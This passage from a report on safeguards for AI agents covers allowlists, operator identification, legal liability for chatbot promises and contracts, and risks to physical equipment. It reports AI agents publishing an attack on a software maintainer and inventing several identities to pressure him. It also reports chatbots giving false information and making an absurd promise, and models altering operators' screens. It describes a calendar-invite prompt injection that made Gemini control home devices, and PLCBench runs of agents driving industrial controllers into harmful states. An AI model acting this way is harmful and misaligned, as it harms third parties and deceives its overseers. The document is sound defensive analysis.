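An article has no recipient, so for publishing, the list would name the places where the agent may post. In the matplotlib case, this would have required more thought from the operator, who had told the agent to keep a public blog and would surely have put it on the list. But the operator wanted the blog to follow the agent's work, and a password-protected page would have served that purpose just as well. Only the operator could then have read the attack on Shambaugh. The agent could still have attacked him in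 a comment on his project, though fewer people would have seen it.

An allowlist restricts some agents more than others, depending on their jobs. It barely limits an agent that orders packaging from six wholesalers. An agent that answers customers can't have a fixed list, but the operator could let it write only to people who have written to it in the past month, and only at the address they used. This rule would block unsolicited mail and still let the agent answer customers, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a rude or false reply to a customer who complains.

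This restriction most hinders agents whose purpose is to approach strangers. An agent that looks for new suppliers is useless if it can write only to existing ones, unless a person adds each new address. An agent that fixes open-source software could submit code only to projects that had agreed to accept it. It would lose access to many projects, including any whose maintainers never answered, but those maintainers wouldn't have to review work they hadn't asked for.

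A mail server or proxy that enforces a list of allowed recipients can be a good protection layer against an agent writing to strangers who never asked to hear from it. This layer would fail mainly because someone made the list too broad or forgot a channel. An operator can test for both by having the agent try to reach an unlisted test account through each channel.

### Verified senders

Email providers already check whether a message comes from the domain in its sender's address. This helps against a stranger impersonating the food company, but not against the company's own agent, whose messages pass the check because the company did send them. AI Village's emails also really came from AI Village.

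Verification would matter more where an agent invents people. In the UK case, the agent tried to convince the maintainer that several independent programmers wanted him to accept the code. If GitHub had tied every account to a verified person or organisation, the agent would have had difficulty appearing as several people. GitHub has checks at sign-up, but XenoSpectrum reports that the agent got around them.

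Stronger checks would burden everybody. GitHub might have to ask millions of honest users for identity documents, and a data leak would then expose those too. Some people also have good reasons to write software under a false name, for example because their employer disapproves or their government might punish them.

A lighter measure is a label that marks an account as an AI agent without naming anyone. Maintainers could then filter out agents' requests for tasks they want to keep for people. A label can also soften an attack, as Shambaugh's reaction shows, because the target knows there is no enraged person behind it. An honest operator loses little by using one, apart from replies from people who ignore labeled accounts. But the measure relies on operators being honest, and an agent that invents human identities would be unlikely to label them. The victim also can't learn from the label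 whom to ask for a correction.

### A named responsible operator

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners, make owners liable for what their agents do, and require platforms to enforce both. When he wrote this, nobody had come forward as the agent's operator, so he didn't know whom to ask to switch it off, though he could reply in public.

The AISI case suggests that it helps when an agent's operator is known. AISI had security staff watching its systems, stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, and contacted GitHub and the people affected. MJ Rathbun's operator let the agent run for six more days. Being known doesn't alone explain the difference, since AISI is a government institute with resources that few private operators have, but a known operator does give victims and platforms someone to contact.

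Naming the operator can't prevent the first article, because the agent publishes it before anyone looks up the name. In a layer of protection analysis, naming would mostly affect how often the cause occurs. An operator who expects to answer for an agent's writing is more likely to read it and set narrower instructions, and less likely to tell the agent never to ask. If this cut the number of harmful articles from 0.2 to 0.1 a year (invented figures), the analyst would start from the lower number. Also counting the operator's name as a separate layer would count the same effect twice.

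The food company has almost nothing to lose from this, because its name is already on its emails. It only needs to add a contact address that a person reads and the agent can't reply from. A private hobbyist risks more, because an angry crowd could harass them. Shambaugh withheld clues about the location of the matplotlib agent's operator because he didn't want a witch hunt.

A platform could reduce that risk by privately recording each operator's identity, passing on complaints, and disclosing the name only if a court orders it. Operators can also prove that they control an agent without naming themselves. Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to run MJ Rathbun to send him a unique code and post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the sender could operate the account, but not who had written its articles.

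Model developers can't enforce such a rule alone, because many people run open models on their own computers, where developers can't see what an agent does. The sites where agents publish are better placed to enforce it. They could refuse posts from agents with no registered operator, but they would first have to identify which accounts belong to agents.

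## Promises and contracts that bind the company: Air Canada and the law since

A polite, well-meant message can also do damage if it promises something the company never intended to offer. Suppose a customer complains to the food company about a late delivery, and the agent offers her free delivery for two years. The email contains no confidential data or insults, goes to someone who wrote first, and uses one message of the daily quota. Its cost depends on whether the law requires the company to honour the offer.

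### What Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced "bereavement" fares to people who travel because a close relative has died. Its chatbot wrongly told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel.

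Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto, later bought one back, and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first booking. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

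Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them false or misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Rivers found that an airline owes its customers this duty and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He saw no reason a passenger should have to check one part of a website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have taken the last-minute flight knowing that it would cost full price.

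The award was the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare, including taxes and charges, in Canadian dollars:

$1,630.36 − $979.48 = $650.88

Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to an error in addition.)

The ruling has little formal weight. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Rivers decided it on written submissions, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada said nothing about how its chatbot worked. It also relied on terms in its contract with passengers but did not submit them as evidence, so the case does not settle whether such terms could have protected it.

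Rivers also did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Damages for a misleading statement put the customer where they would have been without it, while damages for breach of contract generally put them where they would have been if the company had kept its promise. The two sums would have been about the same for Moffatt, but they could differ greatly for a supplier who was promised two years of orders. If the company withdrew the next day, the supplier would have lost almost nothing by relying on the promise but could still claim two years of profit for breach of contract.

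### The promise of 100,000 yuan in Hangzhou

A Chinese court reached the opposite result over a much odder promise. In June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. The application was a sibling's, according to *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026). The chatbot gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,374) if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions page, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

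The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025, when the court published a notice about it. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026, when the press began covering it. The judgment was still not public in February, so outsiders know the reasoning only through summaries.

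The fullest is Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in a legal newspaper, which lists four reasons why the promise did not bind the developer:

- An AI system is not a person in Chinese civil law, so it cannot declare an intention of its own or act as anyone's agent or messenger.
- The developer had not used the chatbot to make or pass on such a promise.
- Neither common opinion nor business practice made it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
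- Nothing showed that the developer had ever agreed to be bound by what the chatbot generated.

The man's claim over the false information failed too. The court held that a developer is liable for inaccurate answers only if it was at fault. This developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It had also used common methods to improve accuracy, such as having the chatbot look up documents before answering. The man had no evidence of a loss, and the court found that the false answer had not affected the decision about where to apply.

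The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Both required fault and a loss, and only Moffatt proved them. The rulings do differ on how much a user has to check. In Hangzhou the warnings helped the developer, but the link to the correct policy did not help Air Canada. However, a warning that any answer may be wrong gives the user a reason to check, while a passenger can't tell from a link with the words "bereavement fares" that the page behind it contradicts the answer.

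The chatbots also had different jobs. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024), a law firm's article, compares chatbots with vending machines and parking meters, through which companies have long made contracts. According to the article, a chatbot can bind the company if customers reasonably understand it to be an authorised way to deal with the company. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer passengers' questions about its fares. Few people would think a developer had authorised its general-purpose chatbot to bet 100,000 yuan on the location of a campus.

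The food company's agent is closer to Air Canada's chatbot, because the company gave it a mailbox in the company's name and told it to buy packaging and answer customers. A court that followed the Hangzhou reasoning would struggle to find that the company had never used the agent to make commitments. The court might still find that no customer could reasonably rely on an absurd promise, such as a free cold store.

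### When an agent's acceptance makes a contract

Neither ruling settles what happens when an AI agent accepts a supplier's offer. A contract generally forms when one side accepts the other's offer, and the law treats the offer and the acceptance as expressions of the two sides' wills. Software has no will, so its acceptance has to count as an expression of someone else's will.

The law of agency covers employees and brokers who make contracts for others, but it does not cover AI agents under the American legal definition quoted in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). That definition requires both sides to agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control, and software cannot agree to anything. Legislators have mostly treated such systems as tools.

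In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that each state passes for itself. DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021) reports that every state except New York has done so. Minnesota's version of section 14, *Automated Transactions* in the Minnesota Statutes, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

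Section 10 of the Act deals with errors, but it would rarely help an agent's operator because it protects individuals dealing with someone else's program. An individual who makes a mistake, such as ordering 100 boxes instead of 10, can undo the transaction if the program gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the mistake promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. If the company's own program makes the mistake, the parties' contract and the general law of mistake apply.

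Australia has a similar rule on contract formation. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that, under section 15C of the Electronic Transactions Act 1999, a contract made by an automated message system is not invalid merely because nobody reviewed the system's individual actions. So in both countries, the food company could not escape a contract just by showing that no human had read it.

A newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, covers in more detail whose act the acceptance was and what happens if it was unexpected. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all countries that December. A model law is a draft for legislators to copy and has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2024) contains the articles, and UNCITRAL (2025) adds an official guide to them.

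Article 7 covers attribution, the legal rule for deciding who is responsible for an act carried out by an automated system. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the act is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if that person didn't know about the particular act. According to the guide, a court would look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company that only runs the system as a service for others is not automatically the user, so a purchase by the food company's agent would normally be attributed to the food company, not the model developer.

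Article 7 also prevents anyone from denying attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, which rules out the most obvious excuse for an agent's error. But attribution only identifies the person behind the act, and other law determines whether that person owes anything.

The guide and the Hangzhou court both start from the premise that software has no legal personality. The court reasoned that the chatbot therefore could not make a promise, and found no basis for treating the promise as the developer's. UNCITRAL instead treats the lack of personality as the reason to attribute a system's output to a person. The results may still be compatible, because Article 7 attributes output to someone who used the system "for that purpose", and the developer had not been using its chatbot to promise compensation.

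Article 8 gives the operator a way out. It is optional, because some of the drafters thought existing law was enough and feared that a special rule might interfere with it. Where a country enacts it, and unless the parties agree otherwise, the other party to a contract may not rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

1. The party to which the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
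2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The rule covers what a system does as designed and what it does because of programming errors or interference by a third party. Hidden instructions in a stranger's email would presumably count as interference, but the food company would still have to satisfy the condition about what the supplier knew.

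### Mistaken trades in *Quoine v B2C2*

Where Article 8 does not apply, an operator must rely on the general law of mistake. The leading case about mistakes by software is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside price data, and its software automatically bought ether for two customers with loans to repay, at about 250 times the market price. The seller was a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2. Its programmer had set that price in advance for times when the program lacked market data.

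Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said that completed trades were final. B2C2 sued and won, four to one. The majority held that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades, and that this kind of mistake did not undo a contract. To decide what B2C2 had known, they considered what its programmer had known, because the program only did what he had set it to do. He had not written it believing that a buyer would one day trade by mistake, so B2C2 had not knowingly taken advantage of anyone. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought it more sensible to consider what an honest trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, which was that something had gone badly wrong.

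The majority's approach does little to help a company whose agent accepts a terrible deal, because the company has to show that the other side knew of the mistake. Article 8 helps the company more because it requires only that the other side ought to have known, a standard closer to Mance's view.

It is also unclear how the majority's approach would apply to a language model. Nobody sets a model's replies in advance, so a particular acceptance may not reflect any programmer's beliefs. The trial judge had expected the law on this point to develop as AI advanced. UNCITRAL considered advising courts to infer a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it, but ultimately left the matter to judges.

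### A $96,000 contract behind a $1,000 card cap

Suppose the food company's agent has a card with a cap of $1,000 a month and the job of buying packaging. A supplier offers insulated boxes at $4,000 a month with a minimum term of two years. The agent replies by email that the company accepts. The total price is

24 months × $4,000 = $96,000

The supplier then tries to charge the first $4,000 to the card. The issuer declines the charge because it is over the cap. But the supplier still has an email from the company accepting the offer, and claims that the company owes 96 times the cap.

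The supplier might not recover all of this. If the company refuses the boxes and the supplier never has to make them, many legal systems would deduct what it saves. With invented costs of $3,000 a month, the lost profit would be

24 × ($4,000 − $3,000) = $24,000

and less if the supplier could sell the same capacity to someone else. That is still up to 24 times the cap, before legal fees. The cap therefore has a probability of failure on demand of 1 for the scenario "the agent commits the company to more than it can afford", even though it works perfectly as a limit on card payments.

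Under Article 7, the acceptance counts as the food company's because the two sides had not agreed on an attribution procedure and the company was using the agent to buy packaging. It does so even though the owner never expected a two-year contract.

Article 8 may help if the country has enacted it. The company first has to show that it could not reasonably have expected the agent to accept. According to the guide, courts should consider the kind of transaction and the parties' past practice. If the company had never spent more than $800 a month on packaging, a commitment of $4,000 a month for two years looks unexpected. The supplier could reply that everyone knows language models make mistakes, so any mistake they make can reasonably be expected.

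That reply goes too far, because it would treat every error as expected simply because the system is unpredictable. The drafters can't have meant that, since the guide describes unpredictability as a distinguishing feature of AI systems and says the article is mainly about them. It makes more sense to ask whether the company could have expected this sort of contract. Courts elsewhere will still have difficulty with unpredictability. The law of negligent supervision, for example, limits an employer's liability to what it could foresee, and *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the scholar Kolt questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

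The company then has to show that the supplier knew, or ought to have known, that it did not expect the contract. Here the result depends on what the supplier could see:

| What the supplier could see | Likely result under Article 8 |
|---|---|
| A new customer accepts an ordinary offer at the market price | The company cannot use Article 8 |
| A customer that has bought $800 of boxes a month for three years suddenly commits to $4,000 a month | Uncertain; a careful supplier might have asked, but businesses do expand |
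| The company had told the supplier that its agent may not commit it to more than $1,000 | The supplier probably cannot rely on the acceptance |
| The supplier planted instructions in its offer that made the agent accept | The supplier cannot rely on the acceptance |

The card cap isn't in the table because the company had arranged it privately with the card issuer, so the supplier couldn't see it. The supplier could also infer little from a declined charge, since a payment can fail for many reasons, and by then the agent had already accepted.

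In an American state, the company could not use Article 8 and would have to rely on the general law of mistake, under which the supplier's knowledge also matters.

### Proposed European rules

In April 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers that drafts proposals for legislators, adopted rules for AI assistants that shop for consumers. The rules' 25 articles are not law, but the institute hopes they will inspire legislators (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025).

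Two of the articles deal directly with unwanted contracts. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires suppliers of assistants to build in a step where the consumer confirms a purchase or can object to it, or to let the consumer opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's behaviour is attributed to the consumer if it departs from reasonable expectations.

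These rules would protect the food company's customers but not the company. If a customer's assistant ordered 40 kilograms of salmon for a dinner for four, the customer might not have to pay, and the company could be left with fish it had already cut and packed. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned at the institute's webinar whether the rules are fair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the obligations might be too rigid and hold back innovation.

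The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms for contracts between businesses, which companies could use without waiting for legislation. The project runs until March 2027, according to the institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May that the institute's governing bodies have not approved.

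The draft lets the parties list the automated systems that each may use, or describe the requirements a system must meet. It also offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": one that falls outside limits written into the contract, one that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that departs from the settings the user chose. The first definition is the easiest to apply. If the food company and its supplier had signed a framework agreement limiting automated orders to $1,000, nobody would need to argue about whether a $96,000 commitment was surprising.

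The parties then choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. Under the simplest option, it does not bind the user of the system. A stricter option adds that the user must promptly notify the other side, or the action stands. Another option needs no definition of an unexpected outcome: the user objects, and both parties review the action together. That would be of little use in the packaging dispute, because a supplier hoping for $96,000 is unlikely to agree to release the company.

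The card cap helps slightly with the duty to notify. If nobody reads the agent's email, the declined charge may be the first sign that a contract exists, and the owner can then object. But if the supplier bills at the end of the month, the objection may come four weeks after the acceptance, and a court might not consider that prompt.

The draft can also leave careless operators liable. Under one option, a party that uses a system the agreement does not cover must bear the legal effects of whatever the system does, compensate the other side for losses, and give up any protection against unexpected outcomes. A food company that listed one agent in its agreement and later switched to another without telling the supplier could lose its protection through that change alone. Each party also warrants that its system's settings match the contract, so a company that forgot to set the $1,000 limit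 might avoid the order but still face a claim for breach of warranty.

The texts differ widely in legal force:

| Text | Status | Effect on an agent's mistaken acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | In force in 49 American states | A contract can form without human review; the law of mistake covers the operator's error |
| Electronic Transactions Act 1999, section 15C | In force in Australia | Lack of human review alone does not make the contract invalid |
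| *Quoine v B2C2* | Precedent in Singapore | The contract generally stands unless the other side knew of a mistake about its terms |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | In force only where a country enacts it; Article 8 is optional | The acceptance belongs to the operator, but the other side cannot rely on it if it should have seen that it was unexpected |
| European Law Institute's consumer rules | Proposal to legislators, adopted by the institute in 2025 | A consumer may escape an assistant's unreasonable purchase |
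| European Law Institute's business terms | Unapproved draft of May 2026; would bind only parties that adopt them | The contract itself says which actions bind the operator |

### Limits on the agent's authority

An operator can use safeguards that stop the agent from making a commitment or that deprive the commitment of legal effect, so it doesn't have to rely only on a favourable ruling.

One of the simplest is to have somebody else hold the signing account. The agent may negotiate and prepare a contract, but only the food company's owner can sign it, through an electronic signature service that the agent can't log in to. This control is independent of the agent's error, and the company can audit it by telling the agent to try to sign a test contract. The company also has to check whether the agent can read the owner's email, because many signature services email the signer a link, which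 the agent might be able to open and use to sign. Once the agent can't sign, the probability of failure depends on how carefully the owner reads, as with any human approval.

But a contract often doesn't need a signature. In the packaging example, the agent accepted by ordinary email, and many legal systems would treat that as enough. Denying the agent access to the signing account therefore protects the company only if the other side knows that the company isn't bound until it signs.

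This makes it important to tell suppliers the limits of the agent's authority. The company could state in a notice that an AI agent handles its purchasing email, that the agent can place orders of up to $1,000, and that anything larger or longer than a month needs the owner's signature. Such a notice bears directly on what the supplier ought to have known under Article 8. It should also help under McDermott's test, because a supplier who has read it can't reasonably regard the agent as authorised to agree to a two-year contract. Disclosing that the writer is an AI agent also gives the supplier more reason to query a strange acceptance.

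The notice has to reach the supplier before the deal. Air Canada lost even though its website had the correct policy, so a page of purchasing terms that nobody opens may not protect the food company either. It is better to put the notice in every message the agent sends. The mail server should add the text, because an agent that writes its own footer can leave it out. The company can check this by sending a few messages to a test address.

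The notice should limit the monthly total as well as the size of each order, because an agent limited only to $1,000 per order could still reach the same $96,000 by placing 96 orders. Suppliers can't see what the agent has ordered elsewhere, so each can only be expected to respect a limit on orders placed with it. With six wholesalers and a monthly limit of $1,000 for each, the company could still owe $6,000 a month.

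A notice is an unusual safeguard in layer of protection analysis because it doesn't stop the agent from sending the acceptance or prevent a dispute. It works only if the supplier gives up or a court sides with the company, and no one has measured how often it succeeds. An analyst could reasonably credit it against a supplier that acts in good faith, but should be wary of assigning a low failure probability to a safeguard that may need a lawsuit to work. A notice is also weaker with consumers. Moffatt's complaint was that the airline had given false information about its own policy, and a notice that the chatbot cannot approve refunds would not have corrected it.

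With regular suppliers, the company can agree on an attribution procedure, which takes priority under Article 7. The food company and a wholesaler could agree that an order counts as the company's only if it carries a code from the company's ordering software, which would issue the code only after checking the amount and the length of the commitment. An email from the agent saying "we accept" would have no code, so the wholesaler would know it wasn't an order. The agreement would settle in advance what Article 8 would otherwise leave to a judge. Even in a country that hasn't enacted the Model Law, a court would normally give weight to what two businesses had agreed.

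The procedure is independent of the agent only if the ordering software is. The food company's agent maintains that software through its code-hosting account, so it could remove the check while repairing something else. The agreement binds only those who signed it, so the notice remains the company's main protection when a new supplier finds its address online.

A last safeguard is to take prices and terms from a fixed table. The agent chooses a product and a quantity, and an ordinary program looks up the price and writes the offer or order. The agent then can't offer salmon at a tenth of its price, even if a customer persuades it to. The table must also set a maximum quantity and contract length, and the program should refuse any order that exceeds either. The boxes in the example may have been fairly priced, but the quantity and the two-year term made the contract harmful.

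The same method works for statements of policy. If Air Canada's chatbot had copied its refund answer from the policy page, the two would have matched, and Moffatt would have known before buying the tickets that the airline did not accept claims after travel. The operator still has to keep the table up to date, since an outdated price or policy would go out with every message.

A fixed table doesn't help if the agent can also write freely. Nobody would add a row for a promise to pay 100,000 yuan, but a chatbot with an open text box can make that promise anyway. To prevent this, the company could require templates for any message that mentions money, refunds or future supply, but a program would have to recognise those messages, and it would miss some. An agent that can send only templates avoids the problem, but is much less useful to a customer with an unusual question.

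## Changes to physical equipment: a smart home, a test controller and industrial guidance

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) report planting instructions for Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in the titles of calendar invitations. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation and later followed the instructions, much as Copilot had followed those in EchoLeak's email. Through Google Home, a service that controls household devices, Gemini turned on a boiler, switched on the lights and opened the windows.

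The researchers attacked only their own accounts. According to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), the devices were in a flat in Tel Aviv, and the "windows" were smart shutters over four windows in the living room and kitchen.

A limit on the number of commands would not have helped, because opening the shutters took only one.

### The risk ratings and Google's fixes

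Nassi and colleagues rated each attack with a method they adapted from the car industry. They scored the financial, operational, safety and privacy effects separately and used the worst of the four. They then combined this with a score for how easily someone could carry out the attack:

| Device | Main concern | Risk without new defences | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Someone could photograph the resident or break in | Critical | Medium |
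| Boiler | It could run for hours or days before anyone noticed | High | Low |
| Lights | They could stay on for hours or days | High | Low |

The top rating, "critical", was for loss of privacy. Open shutters are enough to cause that, so it makes little difference to this rating whether Gemini also opened the windows. The risk of burglary was rated one level lower, as "severe", and would be smaller if the windows stayed closed.

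The study rates these attacks "very likely", meaning that they are easy to carry out. An attacker needs a laptop, the victim's email address, a computing graduate's skills and less than a day. The rating doesn't measure how many attacks happen in a year, so an analyst couldn't use it as the frequency of a cause. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against, which is compatible with the study's rating.

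The researchers reported the flaw to Google on 22 February 2025. Google's reply, which they print in full, lists three main changes. Gemini now requires the user's explicit approval before potentially risky operations, including controlling devices. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a filter for planted instructions. It reran the original attacks with many variations and says the defences proved robust, but it gives no failure rate.

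For the shutters, the approval step is the most useful of the three because the user decides before anything moves. The step is independent of the model only if ordinary software triggers the approval request, since a model that a stranger is steering might treat approval as unnecessary.

The lower ratings in the table are the researchers' own estimates for a set of defences they proposed, and not measurements of Google's fixes. They scored six factors from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. With the defences in place, they expected the average to be

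(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17

An average below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". One of the zeros is for preparation time, on the assumption that an attacker would need several months. Attackers may get faster, though, and if three weeks were enough, that score would be 1, the average would rise to 1.33, and the rating for the windows would go back up from medium to high.

Nassi and colleagues treat the disruption itself as minor because a resident can close a window or switch off a boiler. They recommend a button that reverses the assistant's last action. This works for a light, but it does not recover what a burglar took. Similarly, cooling the food company's cold store again does not make thawed fish saleable.

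### What PLCBench tested

Household devices usually carry out the commands an app sends. Industrial equipment is less likely to, because a programmable logic controller (PLC) sits between the command and the machine. A PLC is a small, rugged computer that repeatedly reads sensors, calculates what the process needs, and sends commands to pumps, valves and heaters.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent that can reach such a controller over a network can cause a lasting harmful physical state. The tests used four real commercial controllers, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, connected to simulated plants: a single tank, a heated process, a tank that mixes and heats its contents, and a set of four connected tanks.

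The researchers ordered the agents to do harm. In the heated process, for example, an agent had to hold the temperature above 130 °C for 30 seconds. It received the controller's network address, a description of the plant and some live readings, but had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which stored values mattered. The results therefore measure what agents can do under orders, not how often they would do harm by mistake.

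Five models each made three attempts at all 16 pairings of controller and plant, which gives 240 runs. A run could last up to an hour and 100 actions. Fixed rules, applied to records that the agent could not alter, determined how far it got:

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Wrote a value that the controller accepted | 141 |
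| Wrote a value that the plant's control loop uses | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Thirty-one percent of the runs succeeded. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), while the other four models had between 5 and 15 successes each. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once in each of the 16 pairings, but in all three attempts in only nine of them.

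Most of the early failures came from unfamiliar interfaces. On two of the controllers, only 12 of 60 runs obtained a valid reading. When the researchers replaced all four interfaces with a single common one on a software controller, all 60 runs reached the control loop. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an obscure interface slows an agent down but is not a lasting defence. It does not protect against a company's own agent, because the operator has already connected the agent.

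The researchers also limited each controller to ten successful operations a second, the kind of limit that service providers use. This did not prevent the 75 successes. GPT 5.5's successful runs typically needed only 38 actions in total, some of which went into working out how to communicate with the controller.

### Why a valid command often changes nothing

In 62 runs, the agent changed a value that the control loop uses but failed to produce the harmful state. A controller can accept a command that has no lasting effect on the plant.

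Changing some of the values stored in a controller has no physical effect because they are unrelated to the process. The controller may also overwrite a changed value on its next cycle. If the change persists, it may be too small to matter, or the control loop may counteract it. For example, if an agent forces a heater on, the controller detects the rise in temperature and reduces the heat elsewhere.

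Protective logic makes the agent's task even harder. In the heated process, a trip above 135 °C forced the system to cool, so an agent aiming for 130 °C could easily overshoot and lose its progress. The connected tanks were the hardest because the agent had to raise the level in one above 85% while keeping another between 45% and 60%, and water from one affected the other. Of the 33 runs that reached the control loop there, 11 succeeded.

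With more detailed readings from the plant, the share of runs that went on from the control loop to the full harmful state rose from 44% to 64%. The researchers advise operators not to give an agent both detailed monitoring data and write access. For example, an agent that only reports the cold store's temperature to the owner doesn't need to be able to change it.

This resistance protects the food company less than it might seem to. The agents in PLCBench were often working against the controller, but if an agent has permission to change a set point, the temperature that the controller aims for, the controller will carry out the change. If the agent sets the cold store to 5 °C, the control loop will bring the store to 5 °C and hold it there.

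Zhou and colleagues did not test their proposed defences, and simulated plants cannot show damage to equipment or how human operators would have reacted.

### Physical equipment in other tests, and real incidents

The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on real machinery, including a motor and a robot arm, in an isolated laboratory. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the models reached their goals in all eight scenarios and moved the arm within minutes. A person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect, so the tests don't show what the models would have done unsupervised.

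In one test, a setting that restricted a motor to local control stopped the models from starting it remotely. Such a setting is an easy and effective safeguard for any machine that nobody needs to start remotely, as long as nobody can change the setting over the network.

The models also changed what appeared on the operators' screens. InfoCom warns that an attacker could manipulate a process and disguise its condition at the same time. In layer of protection analysis, an operator watching a screen is therefore not independent of an agent that can write to it. A thermometer on the cold store's wall is a better basis for a human check than a dashboard the agent maintains.

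There is no well-documented case from 2026 of an AI agent causing physical damage outside a laboratory. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) contrasts two events of that summer: OpenAI's agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board, while people physically attacked Germany's electricity supply.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. If an agent spoiled the fish in a cold store, the owner might blame the thermostat and would have little reason to tell anyone. The loss might appear only in the company's accounts, whereas a leaked file or an insulting article has an outside victim who can publicise it. The evidence for the risk of physical harm therefore comes from demonstrations, and nobody can yet estimate from experience how often such harm happens.

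### What the joint guidance says

In December 2025 nine government agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI in operational technology (OT), the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre led the work. The advice is voluntary and is written for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, but much of it would apply equally to a cold store.

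CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Its reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can give operators plausible but false information.

The guidance places language models mainly in the business network, where they can analyse data that the plant exports, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machines. It recommends that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no permanent connection into the plant. Its worked example is a maintenance system that can only read the plant's data and recommends when to service equipment. This system can still give bad advice, as Meta's agent did, but it cannot operate equipment such as pumps.

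CISA says operators should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Keeping a person in the loop can mean sending the AI's recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. CISA also warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before anyone notices. Human oversight is therefore weakest in fast processes, such as the one in which the drum could burst within seconds.

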